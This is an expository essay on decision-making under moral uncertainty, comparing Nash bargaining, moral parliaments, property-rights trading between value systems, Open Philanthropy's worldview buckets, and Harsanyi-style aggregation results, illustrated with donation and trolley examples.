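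The objection also applies more widely than Cotton-Barratt and Greaves suggest. They say that expected choiceworthiness has no direct analogue of the problem if the theories treat the issues as separable. This is right if the agent has one scale for all her decisions. If the scores in Jenny's table were on such a scale, killing would gain one point on one theory and lose 19 on the other, so she shouldn't kill, whatever she does with the money. But if she sets the scale afresh for each decision, by equalising the gap between best and worst, each of her two choices is a tie. Newberry and Ord similarly observe that the question of how many decisions to put before a moral parliament is closely related to that of how many options to include when putting theories on a common scale. So the objection favours expected choiceworthiness over Nash bargaining only if there is a good way to set one scale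 for a wide range of decisions.

### Splitting the money or gambling it

The Nash formula also seems to explain why people divide their giving. Suppose there are no clinics, and the donor can choose only between bed nets and the future part's charity. With the worst case as the disagreement point, the best division under the formula is exactly 60/40. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means giving everything to one charity, unless the two tie. The Nash formula produces the split without assuming, as Plant does, that each part has a share of the money before bargaining starts.

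But the formula ranks a gamble equally with the split. A lottery with a 60% chance of sending all $10,000 to health and a 40% chance of sending it all to future generations has the same expected scores as the split. Only expected scores enter the product, so by this formula the donor should be indifferent between the two. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole amount.

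They trace the problem to the kind of caution the formula involves. Maximising the product of the gains is equivalent to maximising the credence-weighted average of their logarithms. A logarithm rises more slowly as the gain grows, so the formula favours options on which no theory's expected gain is very small. But the formula takes each theory's expectation over the facts before applying the logarithm, so its caution applies only to differences between the theories' expected gains.

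The preprint's example has two equally likely states of the world and two equally credible theories, with a disagreement point of zero. Act A scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in one state, and the reverse in the other state. Act B scores 2 on the first theory and 1 on the second in both states. If the scores share a scale, both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. The Nash product is 1.5 for A and about 1.41 for B, so the formula ranks A higher. (The preprint gives the products as 0.58 and 0.5, which are their base-2 logarithms, but the ranking is the same.) Yet in either state, A scores 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, just as B does, so A is no safer for someone who wants to avoid a low score on either theory.

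Newberry and Ord describe a kind of compromise that shows the same weakness. Suppose, for example, that option A scores 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B scores 1 and 10, and option C scores 5 on both. Newberry and Ord think C would be more appropriate than either extreme, and they count it against expected choiceworthiness that it could never recommend C, whatever the credences and the scale. The Nash formula wouldn't choose C either, because a coin toss between A and B has a higher expected score, 5.5, on both theories. Anyone who prefers C because it avoids an outcome that is barely acceptable on one theory will consider this a flaw in the formula.

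One reply is that moral theories might themselves be risk averse. Lloyd's version of the donor's case assumes only that neither theory is risk loving, so both could rank $6,000 for certain above a 60% chance of $10,000. Suppose each theory values a donation by the square root of its size. The formula still selects the 60/40 division, and now ranks it strictly above the gamble. On the health theory, for instance, the split has 77% of the value of giving everything to health, while the gamble has 60%.

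However, expected choiceworthiness also recommends a split in this case. If we assume a full donation is equally valuable on both theories, about $6,900 goes to health and $3,100 to future generations, but another scale would change these amounts. The Nash formula still has the advantage of matching the donor's credences without a common scale, but it is not the only rule that explains splitting.

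Another reply accepts the gamble, because if thousands of donors each tossed a weighted coin, about 60% of the money would still reach health charities. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves set this reply aside because they want to know how one agent should handle her own uncertainty before asking how a group should coordinate. Greaves has another reason for doubting that splitting supports the formula. People are similarly drawn to hedging when they are unsure about facts, but the formula recommends hedging only between moral theories.

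The preference for lotteries also violates Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that if L is at least as good as M, then a lottery between L and any third option N is at least as good as the same lottery with M in place of L. So someone indifferent between two options should also be indifferent between either of them and a coin toss over both. When Jenny considers the killing by itself, both of her options have a product of zero, but the coin toss has a positive product. If the coin lands on killing and she applies the formula again before acting, a new toss again has the higher product, so by the formula she should toss again.

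Cotton-Barratt and Greaves don't treat the violation as an objection in itself, because any rule that really differs from expected choiceworthiness must break at least one of the axioms. The violation proves that the Nash formula isn't just expected choiceworthiness with a particular choice of scale. Their point about the axioms seems fair, but the formula still doesn't give Jenny the reason she needs to act on the first toss.

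### Theories with enormous stakes

Heiyau, another of Cotton-Barratt and Greaves's characters, is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But there are about ten billion billion of them alive at any time, more than a billion times the number of humans. She reasons that even a tiny chance that they suffer outweighs everything else, so she devotes almost all her time and money to helping them. Many people find this fanatical. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected choiceworthiness on these grounds and develops alternatives that treat moral theories like members of a society and combine their welfare.

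The Nash formula resists fanaticism because multiplying a theory's scores doesn't increase its influence. Suppose Heiyau has 1% credence in a theory on which insects matter, and can only choose between helping insects and supporting ordinary causes. Whether it uses the worst case or the random dictator, the formula gives her a 1% chance of helping the insects. If there were a million times as many insects, the chance would still be 1%.

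But this protection depends on the disagreement point. Failing to agree might be a catastrophe on her ordinary moral views but no worse than supporting ordinary causes on the insect theory. On her ordinary views, switching from ordinary causes to helping insects is then a small loss, and going from there to the catastrophe is a much larger one. If the larger loss is more than 99 times the smaller, where 99 is the ratio of her credences, the formula allocates everything to insects. This is because her ordinary views have so much to lose from disagreement that their bargaining position is weak even with 99% of the weight.

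Cotton-Barratt and Greaves say it is unclear whether real cases meet this condition, because it is unclear what the disagreement point should be. They also doubt that avoiding fanaticism is always right. Nick Beckstead has argued that an agent whose decision theory avoids it will sometimes reject a tiny reduction in the chance of a prize in return for an arbitrarily large increase in its value. Someone who finds Heiyau's conclusion absurd may be willing to accept this consequence, and for that person the formula's main attraction is that it resists fanaticism.

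Greaves points out that the formula gives almost no guidance if the agent has any credence in a theory on which all outcomes are equally good. No option counts as a gain according to that theory, so one factor in the product is always zero and every option ties. Under expected choiceworthiness, the theory would add the same amount to every option and would not change their ranking.

The natural fix is to leave indifferent theories out of the product, but then a tiny change in a theory can sharply change its influence. If the donor has 30% credence in complete nihilism, it would have no effect on her choice. Suppose she instead has 30% credence in a view on which nothing matters except, by the tiniest margin, whether she gives to the opera. That view would get the full weight of its 30%, because rescaling a theory's utilities doesn't change the bargaining outcome.

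### Voting instead of multiplying

Newberry and Ord's parliament sets terms by vote. Under their preferred method, "proportional chances voting", delegates can trade votes, form coalitions and put new options on the agenda. As in Bostrom's version, they then vote as if a lottery would decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

The parliament avoids tossing coins. In Greaves's meal case, if the delegates have nothing to trade, 90 of the 100 vote for meat and you eat it. But that leaves the minority theory worse off than the Nash formula would, since the formula gives the minority's option at least a 10% chance. The case also shows that the parliament, like the formula, can ignore high stakes in a single choice between two options.

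The parliament's disagreement point is the random dictator's lottery, which the delegates expect if they make no deals and each votes for its favourite option. This makes the random dictator a less arbitrary starting point for a defender of the Nash formula who is willing to adopt the parliamentary picture. But the parliament doesn't predict which deal the delegates will make. In the donor's swap, they would have reason to agree on some payment between $316 and $1,500, but the voting rule doesn't determine which. The Nash formula could be used to determine the payment.

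Voting can also produce cycles, a familiar problem in political theory. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. The first ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. An agent who followed the majority in pairwise choices could switch from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect. The Nash formula reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since it gives the majority's option a two-thirds chance of winning in each pair.

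### Bargaining or averaging

In the 2019 preprint, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. Their two reasons were the indifference between splitting and gambling and the problem of small worlds. They thought the most plausible way to resist this conclusion was to appeal to fanaticism. In the abstract of the published article, they instead call it an open question which of the two approaches is superior.

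The version they have in mind sets the common scale from the structure of each theory's scores, for example by equalising the range or the variance. It often agrees with the Nash formula. In one of their examples, option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C scores 0 and 1, and option B scores 0.7 on both. With the worst case as the disagreement point, the formula selects B whenever the agent's credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%, and so does expected choiceworthiness with equal ranges. At 80% credence, expected choiceworthiness selects A, whereas the formula selects a lottery with a one-third chance of A and a two-thirds chance of B.

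They also give different results for the donor's swap. With equal ranges, expected choiceworthiness sends all $10,000 to the clinics, which leaves the future part with a score of 2,000, half what it would have had under the 60/40 split. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* prefers bargaining to equalising the variance for a similar reason: equalising can leave a party worse off than it would have been without a compromise. Separate agents could refuse such a deal, but the donor's future part can't refuse anything, so the argument applies to her only if that part already has a claim to its $4,000.

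## Giving each value system its own resources

The donor's future part can object to losing its $4,000 only if it has a claim to the money. Lloyd's 2022 working paper, *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, proposes a basis for that claim. Under this approach, each part owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in its theory. It can spend that share on anything the agent could, or trade with the other parts. The agent should do what the parts would together do after trading.

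### What each part owns

The idea comes from economics. When resources are scarce, a society can give each person some property and let people trade. Well-informed people trade only when both sides gain, so if the starting shares are fair, free trade should improve on them without cheating anyone. Lloyd thinks moral uncertainty is also partly a problem of scarcity. A surgeon who is unsure whether she may kill one patient to save five others with his organs would face no dilemma if she had an unlimited supply of organs.

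Parts can own time as well as money. Lloyd's character Kathleen has to choose both a career and where to donate. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that she has ten working years and the same 60/40 credences as the donor, so her health part owns six of the years and her future part owns four. She would have $100,000 a year left after living costs if she wrote software, or $50,000 if she did climate research. The health part mainly wants money for health charities, whereas the future part thinks her research would do far more good than her donations.

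With no deal, the health part writes software for six years and donates $600,000. The future part does research for four years and donates its $200,000 in wages to climate charities. But the future part could buy two of the health part's years and pay with all $300,000 in wages from its six years of research. Health charities would then get $700,000, and Kathleen would do two more years of research.

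This deal fails if Kathleen can't do research part time. The future part would have to buy all six of the health part's years, in which the health part can earn $600,000. But the future part could offer at most $500,000, the wages from all ten years of research. Kathleen should then write software for ten years and split her donations 60/40.

Without a deal, each part spends its own share, so the donor's disagreement point is the 60/40 split. The random dictator gave the same expected scores, but the two defaults differ if one theory is more cautious than the other. Suppose the health theory values a donation by the square root of its size, while the future theory values every dollar equally. To the health theory, a 60% chance of getting all the money is then worth the same as getting 36% of it for certain. Lloyd calculates that health charities get only half the money if Cotton-Barratt and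 Greaves's formula starts from the random dictator, and about 43% if it starts from the worst case. He sees no reason why a theory should lose money for being cautious, and a part that owns $6,000 can keep it.

Ownership also determines which part has to compensate the other when one objects to the other's plans. Lloyd compares this to a case where one person knows embarrassing facts about another. If the law allows gossip, the victim has to pay the gossip to keep quiet, but if the law forbids it, the gossip has to pay the victim for permission to talk. Lloyd lets each part do anything the agent could do, so a part that objects to another's project has to offer that part something in return for stopping.

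The starting shares need a defence. Lloyd notes that people often spread their savings evenly over whatever funds a provider offers, so they may put four fifths into bonds just because the list has four bond funds and one stock fund. The urge to split donations could be a similar bias. He replies that his intuition about donations survives reflection much better than any intuition about splitting investments, but this reply won't persuade anyone who doesn't share his intuition.

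As with the Nash formula, multiplying all of a theory's stakes doesn't increase its influence. Lloyd accepts this because he doubts that anyone can compare stakes across theories, but people who think such comparisons make sense will see it as a serious flaw.

### How the parts reach a contract

Lloyd doesn't use the Nash formula to choose between deals, because it requires every theory to follow expected utility theory, and some theories don't. He tentatively proposes a rule called Position Maximin:

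- List the deals that every part finds at least as good as no deal, leaving out any deal that is open to a Pareto improvement.
- For each deal on the list, work out what fraction of the list each part considers no better than that deal.
- Choose the deal whose lowest fraction is highest.

In the donor's swap, the listed payments range from $316 to $1,500. The rule selects the midpoint, $908, because any other payment would fall in the lower half of one part's ranking. The Nash formula with credences as exponents gave $1,026. That figure favours the health part more because the formula uses the credences twice, to set the no-deal outcome and as exponents, while Lloyd uses them only to set the shares.

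The weakness of this rule is that its choice depends on which deals are on the list. Suppose the health part ranks three deals X, Y, Z, from best to worst, and the future part ranks them Z, Y, X. The rule selects Y. Now add two slight variants of Z, which the future part likes a little more than Z and the health part a little less. Z is now in the middle of both rankings, so the rule selects Z, although X, Y and Z haven't changed. Lloyd assumes that money and time have a natural unit, such as dollars rather than squared dollars, but separate options have none. He doesn't claim that Position Maximin is the best rule available.

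Contracts can also cover later choices. In one of Lloyd's cases, an agent with equal credence in two theories has 100 units of a resource to spend now and will have another 100 later. One theory's favourite good is available only now, and the other theory's favourite only later. If each part spends its own half each time, both score 750. If they spend everything on one favourite now and everything on the other later, both score 1,100. (Lloyd adds that the agent should follow only the contracts her parts would have made with her present evidence and credences.)

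### When donations cancel out

Kaczmarek and colleagues keep the shares but go back to the Nash formula, this time without exponents. They call the result Moral Marketplace Theory. For the donor's swap, it also gives a payment of $908.

Their case Procreation concerns Jane, who is giving away her life savings. Half her credence is in total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people makes the world better. The other half is in anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She could fund a fertility programme that leads to two more births or a contraception programme that prevents two pregnancies. Both theories also see some good in malaria nets, but much less than in their favourite programme. Let f, c and m be the fractions of her savings that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The scores are then

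- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each part spends its half on its favourite programme, the two donations cancel out and the result scores zero on both theories. Each part does better by its own standard by funding its favourite, whatever the other part does, so neither can fix this alone. But if they agree to spend everything on nets, the result scores 3 on both theories. The product of their gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is highest when all the money goes to nets. So Jane should fund only nets, even though they are less than a third as good as the favourite programme on each theory.

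This is the answer only if her credences are nearly equal. With 60% credence in total utilitarianism, the formula allocates about 12% of the money to fertility and the rest to nets. With 70%, fertility's share rises to 34%.

Plant considers a similar conflict in which one part has £1,000 and the other has £1. He suggests that the richer part might refuse to compromise and let the other part slightly counteract its spending. Refusing would make sense if the only possible deal were to give everything to the shared cause. But the richer part could offer to match the other's £1. If each moved £1 to the shared cause, the net effect of their opposed spending would stay the same, and both would gain.

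Kaczmarek and colleagues also claim that their theory keeps morality from becoming too demanding. Suppose George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a charity asks him for the money to save a child's life. He has most of his credence in a common-sense view that giving is optional, and the rest in Peter Singer's view that he must give. They say that George may give everything, or give only the Singerian part's share and spend the rest on the car. The common-sense part is indifferent, so it has no reason to trade.

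I think this conflicts with their own approach to bargaining.

If the common-sense part is indifferent, giving everything is a Pareto improvement. One axiom of the Nash solution requires bargainers to make every available Pareto improvement, so George can justify the car only if one of his parts wants it.

### Choices that nobody can divide

Some choices can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley. For these, Lloyd uses the random dictator's lottery, but lets the parts trade chances before the draw or agree on what the winner will do. If the agent has several indivisible things to allocate, there is a separate draw for each thing. With 100 scholarships and 60% credence in the health theory, the health part would very probably control between 50 and 70 of them. As the units get smaller and more numerous, the result approaches the ordinary 60/40 split.

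Kaczmarek and colleagues use the same lottery in a case called Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are trapped in shaft A of a flooding mine and 20 canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals inside it but drowns the others. If you block neither, six giraffes and 12 canaries survive. If you partially block both, debris washes in and every animal dies. You find two views equally plausible: Singer's, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

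| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partially block both | 0 | 0 |

(Counting the survivors would give 18 and 9 for blocking neither, but the deal comes out the same.)

Dividing the bricks between the two views would kill everything. If they held a lottery for the bricks and made no deal, Singer's view would block shaft B and Kagan's would block shaft A, for expected scores of 15 and 7.5. Both views do better if they agree to block neither shaft, whichever wins, and this agreement is also the Nash solution.

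Sometimes the parts have nothing to trade. In the trolley case, you have 10% credence in a theory that requires you to push one man to save two, and 90% in a theory that forbids it. The lottery leaves a 10% chance that you push him. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant disagree about this result. One finds it plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer an alternative like the moral parliament's, in which the lottery guides the bargaining but you then do whatever the lottery was most likely to select, which in this case is not pushing the man.

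That alternative can leave a part worse off than it would be with no deal. Suppose your credence in Singer's view in Mining Safari is 75%. His part now expects 17.5 without a deal, so it won't agree to block neither shaft for certain, which would give it only 16. If contracts can include coin tosses, the Nash solution is to block shaft B with 48% probability and neither shaft with 52%. You would then follow the likelier option and block neither, which gives Singer's part 16.

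Plant has no formula for these cases and relies on ordinary intuitions about bargaining. He allows that a part with more credence might simply overpower a weaker one and order the meat. But he expects it usually to hold back, because the parts also own shares of the agent's future time and money, and the weaker part could refuse to cooperate later. This gives the stronger part a reason to bargain only if it will want something from the weaker part.

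Lotteries also bring back the problem of small worlds, in which Jenny tossed one coin to decide about the killing and another to decide about the donation. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that she should choose among all the plans she can decide on now. She can easily decide both questions together, so she should let two die and fund work on extinction risk. Nobody can decide now on a plan for a whole life, so the rule doesn't require one. The rule is less arbitrary than grouping decisions by hand, but it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead someone can plan.

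### Which deals are available

Parts with their own resources can make the swaps, wagers and loans described earlier, as well as two other kinds of deal. In a compromise, they pool money for a project that is no part's favourite, as Jane's parts did. In a common-cause deal, they help or restrain each other because one part's failure would hurt them all.

| Deal | What it needs | How it can fail |
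|---|---|---|
| Compromise | A project that every part rates fairly highly | The parts' values overlap too little |
| Swap | Concessions that cost the giver less than they are worth to the receiver | Each part cares most about the same issue |
| Wager | A fact that affects the value of money more for one part than for another | The loser can't or won't pay |
| Loan | One part with better opportunities now and another that can wait | The borrower defaults |
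| Common cause | A shared reputation, staff or income | A strong part uses the threat of a split to control a weak one |

If the parts pool all their money in a compromise project and each dollar does as much good as the last, the donor's health part needs the project to be at least 60% as good as bed nets, and her future part needs it to be at least 40% as good as its favourite charity. The clinics score only 20% by the future part's standard, so the parts need a swap instead. Jane's nets could work as a compromise with a score of 30% because the donations her parts gave up were achieving nothing.

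Swaps can also limit harm. People tend to eat more meat as they become richer, so a part that cares about animals may object to some projects that reduce poverty. The health part could agree to avoid the projects most likely to expand factory farming if the animal part agreed to avoid campaigns that would hurt the poor most.

Two departments of an organisation, unlike the donor's parts, might bet with each other because they disagree about the facts, such as how fast AI will advance. But if a department bets on rapid progress and progress stalls, its donors may leave just as it has to pay.

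Shared interests also work differently for departments than for the parts of a single donor. A department that wants to spend its whole budget on insects might keep funding campaigns for hens, because public ridicule of its insect work would cost the other departments donations. Those departments can threaten to cut ties if it refuses to fund hens or breaks a deal. The donor's parts depend on each other even more, since they share one salary, but they can't make that threat because none of them can leave.

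### Worldview diversification

Philanthropists were dividing money between value systems before Lloyd proposed his theory. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) explained why Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he co-founded, put substantial resources behind every worldview it found highly plausible. (Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and a note on the post warns that some of the content may be outdated.) He defined a worldview as a mixture of moral, factual and methodological beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. For example, he estimated that campaigns against caging hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but the campaigns did no good if hens don't matter.

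One of Karnofsky's arguments relies on diminishing returns and doesn't assume that the agent has parts. Suppose that giving a cause ten times as much money does only twice as much good. If one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others, giving it all the money achieves 10 units of good, while an even split achieves 14.

His other argument imagines people with different values who have to agree on how to use resources before they know who will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with vastly more than the others will put some money into each person's most important cause. With ten people and the same diminishing returns, a rich person who splits her money evenly does half as much good by her own standard as she could have, but she gains a great deal if she turns out to be poor. If each person is equally likely to be the rich one, each expects five times as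 much good with the agreement as without it.

This argument depends on diminishing returns. If every dollar did as much good as the last, a guaranteed tenth of the money would be worth no more in expectation than a one-in-ten chance of all of it. Karnofsky says cash transfers to the global poor come close to this case. The argument also seems harder to apply to parts of an agent than to separate people. Each person behind the veil might end up poor, but a funder's worldviews have no wealth of their own, and the funder decides how many of them take part in the agreement.

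In a 2018 post, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into buckets, each with its own standard for grants. The alternative was to measure all grants on one scale, which the post shows is difficult because the same credences can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the unit. Suppose you have equal credence in a view on which a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a view on which it doesn't count at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical and chickens hardly matter.

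The post's simplest alternative is to give each worldview an equal bucket, which it calls "blunt and unprincipled". One problem is that the split depends on how you count worldviews. Open Philanthropy considered four, combining a long-term or near-term focus with including or excluding animals, then treated the two long-term views as nearly the same. Long-term causes get half the money if those two views have separate buckets, but a third if they share one. Shares based on credence avoid this problem because merging two views adds their credences.

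The organisation expected to give at least half its capital to long-term causes and about 10% to "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that doesn't rest on exotic or speculative claims. It also planned to spend at least $50 million a year on policy and the same on scientific research, partly to build expertise. So it would not have based its whole budget on the worldviews' own goals.

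Open Philanthropy also wanted worldviews to make deals that would give each one more money when it had unusually good opportunities. In its example, campaigns for hens do the equivalent of improving five years of human life per dollar, if a chicken counts 0.5% as much as a human. The best ordinary health charities improve one year for every $500. A newly found treatment for a rare disease would improve two million years of human life for $1 million, or two years per dollar. That is 1,000 times as good as the usual health grant, but the hen campaigns still rank first on a single scale. A bucket of money reserved for the human-centred worldview could fund the treatment at once, and if the bucket were empty, there would be an excellent reason to borrow.

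### What fixed budgets miss

Buckets that can't trade will miss such opportunities. Nuño Sempere has argued that fixed yearly budgets imply inconsistent relative values, and so leave gains unrealised. Suppose a funder gives $10 million a year to health and $10 million to animal welfare, and that moving $1 million either way would have these effects:

| | Lives saved by $1 million for health | Hens freed by $1 million for animals |
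|---|---|---|
| This year | 200 | 1 million |
| Next year | 100 | 2 million |

The funder could free another 5,000 hens for each life she gave up saving this year, and 20,000 next year. If she sticks to her budgets in both years, no single exchange rate between hens and lives explains her marginal choices. Both buckets would gain if she moved $1 million from animals to health this year and moved it back next year. Over the two years, she would save 100 more lives and free a million more hens.

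This is an argument against fixed budgets but not against ownership, because parts that owned their budgets could make this loan. Finding such trades is harder, because the funder has to estimate next year's opportunities for both causes. If the animal campaigns turn out worse than she expected, the animal bucket may lose by lending. But she doesn't need to decide how many hens are worth a life, since such a trade benefits both causes.

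### Whether a central funder is bargaining

In Open Philanthropy's plan, the funders of Good Ventures, the foundation it advised, had the final say over how much each bucket received. Suppose a funder in that position moves $10 million from animal welfare to pandemic research because pandemics look urgent. If animal welfare gets nothing in return, she has changed her priorities without any bargain. If she later pays back enough to leave animal welfare better off by its own standard, she has made a trade that two bargainers might have agreed to. But she set both budgets, approved the loan and could have cancelled the repayment. Because she can take back either budget whenever she likes, the budgets are more like allowances than property belonging to each value system.

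Lloyd's theory is compatible with this because its market is only a model for working out what the agent should do. Whether the model should constrain the funder depends on the argument for giving each part a proportional share.

What the buckets represent also matters. The Open Philanthropy post left open how far to treat worldviews as agents with different goals or as factual beliefs with probabilities. If a funder thinks a vaccine has a 50% chance of working, it would be odd to give half the budget to the part of her that believes in it. She should estimate the vaccine's expected benefit by each value system's standard. Since a worldview mixes values with factual beliefs, she would have to separate them before deciding what each value system should own.

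An organisation can come closer to real bargaining by giving its departments budgets that they can save, lend or withhold. If the head of animal welfare knows that next year's campaigns will be unusually good, they can refuse to make a loan that the funder would have approved. The departments can therefore negotiate with each other during the year, but the funder can still undo whatever they agreed when she sets the next year's budgets.

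## Whether full trading leaves a single set of weights

Suppose the donor refuses on principle to let her parts trade. She splits her money 60/40 in both years instead of making the loan, which would have done 1,000 more units of good by each part's standard. She has chosen the plan that both of her value systems rank lower. If she cares only about what those value systems value, nothing makes up for the loss.

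This argument for internal trade only compares plans, so it doesn't depend on whether parts can make promises or hold debts. If the donor also values treating the two causes evenly each year, that value should have a part of its own. If one missed trade is a reason to change her plan, so is the next, until no available plan is better for one part without being worse for another. Several results suggest that an agent who has made all these trades will act as if she gave each part a fixed weight on a single scale of value.

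### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known result is about a society rather than a single agent. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how an observer should rank prospects, which are options with uncertain outcomes, on behalf of everyone in a society. Applied to an agent with several parts, his theorem has these conditions:

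- Each part's ranking of prospects follows expected utility theory, and all the parts use the same probabilities.
- The agent's overall ranking also follows expected utility theory.
- If every part is indifferent between two prospects, so is the agent. (This is a version of the Pareto condition.)

So the agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities plus a constant (Mongin 1994). The constant never affects a choice.

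*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) explains where the sum comes from with an example about dividing fruit, and the same reasoning works for the donor. Suppose she can fund a clinic, a research institute, both or neither. Her health part cares only about the clinic, and her future part only about the institute. Suppose also that she could decide by one of two coin tosses. The first determines whether she funds both projects or neither, and the second determines which single project she funds. Each part has a 50% chance of getting its project either way, so both parts are indifferent between the tosses and the donor must be too. By expected utility theory, the average value of "both" and "neither" then equals the average value of "clinic only" and "institute only". If funding neither has a value of zero, the value of funding both equals the value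 of funding the clinic alone plus the value of funding the institute alone.

Smaller projects fit on the same scale. If the health part values a small clinic as much as an 80% chance of the full one, the small clinic has 80% of the full one's overall value. The total therefore includes the health part's utility multiplied by a constant, which is that part's weight.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that in the 1955 version the weights needn't even be positive, because the Pareto condition covers only cases where every part is indifferent. Every weight is positive under a stronger condition, which requires the agent to prefer any prospect that some part prefers and no part disprefers.

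Some philosophers reject the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. A donor who can't bear to leave both causes unfunded might prefer the coin toss that always funds one project. She would have to give up the Pareto condition for gambles, though she could keep it for outcomes that are certain. Others deny that the overall ranking must satisfy expected utility theory, especially the Independence axiom. The Nash formula also violates that axiom, so we can't use Harsanyi's theorem to conclude that an agent who bargains by the formula will have fixed weights.

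### One bargain or many

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives weights without assuming anything about the agent's overall ranking. On a graph with the health part's expected score on one axis and the future part's on the other, each point stands for a policy, which is a plan for every situation the agent might face. Since she can toss a coin to choose between two policies, she can reach any point on the straight line between them. The points she can reach therefore form a convex shape, which has no dents.

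Efficient policies, which allow no Pareto improvement, lie on the outer edge of the shape. At any point on that edge, you can lay a ruler that touches the shape without cutting into it. The ruler's slope gives a pair of weights, and no policy has a higher weighted sum than the one at that point.

A Nash bargain over a whole policy always selects an efficient one, because any improvement for one part at no cost to the others would raise the product of the gains. It therefore maximises some weighted sum. If the deal is a, part i's weight in that sum is

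wᵢ = pᵢ / (uᵢ(a) − dᵢ),

which is the agent's credence in the theory divided by that theory's gain from the deal. (To derive this, take the logarithm of the Nash product. When a gain of size g grows slightly, its logarithm grows by about 1/g times as much.)

Suppose the donor bargains once over both years of the loan, with the yearly 60/40 split as the disagreement point. Under the Nash formula, the future part lends $4,000 and gets $4,800 back. The health part gains 1,200 and the future part 800, so their weights are 0.6/1,200 and 0.4/800, which are equal. With equal weights, all of the first year's money should go to health, because it does one and a half times as much good there. In the second year, a dollar adds the same amount to the weighted sum whichever part gets it, so the weights alone don't determine the $4,800 repayment.

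Critch recognises that where the edge of the shape is straight, the same weights fit every point along it. He suggests altering the parties' utilities very slightly, so that the edge curves and each point has its own weights.

If the donor instead applies the formula to each year separately, she splits her money 60/40 both times. In the outbreak year, that split maximises a weighted sum only if a unit of good for future generations counts as much as 1.5 units for health. In the following year, it does only if the two count equally. No single pair of weights fits both choices, so her overall plan is inefficient even though each split is efficient on its own. Jenny's two separate coin tosses failed in the same way.

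An agent with fixed weights acts just like someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness on a particular common scale. Each part's weight is then its credence times a conversion rate between theories. If the health part has a credence of 60% and the future generations part 40%, equal weights imply that one unit of good for future generations is worth 1.5 units for health.

The donor may not believe this rate is correct. There is a similar dispute about what Harsanyi's weights mean. John Broome thought the theorem presupposes comparisons between people's welfare, while Richard Jeffrey thought such comparisons follow from it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk side with Harsanyi, who held that a rational person must act as if they made such comparisons. On that view, the donor can use the rate without believing it measures anything.

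### Contracts between parts with vetoes

An agent might never hold a grand bargain, and simply let each part veto any change it dislikes. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that such an agent would still tend towards a single scale, because its parts would gain by giving up some of their vetoes. (Wentworth had defended the opposite view four years earlier.)

In their example, John and David share a pizza. When someone offers them a different one, they swap only if both prefer it. Their utilities are:

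| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Suppose they get one offer each evening. On 40 evenings they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and on the other 60 they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. With the vetoes in place, they eat mushroom 40 times and anchovy 60 times. They could instead sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over anchovy, and a random draw gives David a two-thirds chance of losing his veto over pepperoni. On average, they would then eat anchovy 60 times, as before, and pepperoni 40 times. John's expected total would rise from 140 to 180, and David's from 220 to 260.

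This contract also fits a single set of weights. If David's utilities count twice as much as John's, anchovy and pepperoni both score 7 and mushroom scores 4. Changing from mushroom to anchovy then raises the weighted sum, and changing from anchovy to pepperoni leaves it the same. The pair therefore maximise that sum whether or not David keeps his veto.

Before the contract, no utility function could describe the pair's choices. They have no preference between mushroom and anchovy or between anchovy and pepperoni. A utility function would have to represent both as ties, which would make mushroom and pepperoni tie as well, and they don't. Wentworth and Lorell argue that wherever an agent's preferences have a gap like this, its parts can sign a contract that makes a worse outcome less likely and a better one more likely. The parts therefore have a reason to keep signing contracts until the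 agent's preferences are complete. Its options can then be ranked, with ties allowed, and a utility function can describe its choices.

In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Elliott Thornley, who had proposed incomplete preferences as a way to build AI systems that can be shut down, objects that an agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. He points out that an agent following the veto rule considers only the next swap, while one following his alternative, the Caprice Rule, considers whole sequences of swaps. It rejects a sequence if another is at least as good for every part and better for some part, then chooses arbitrarily among those that remain. If John and David know that they can swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, they won't end up with mushroom, but they can still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

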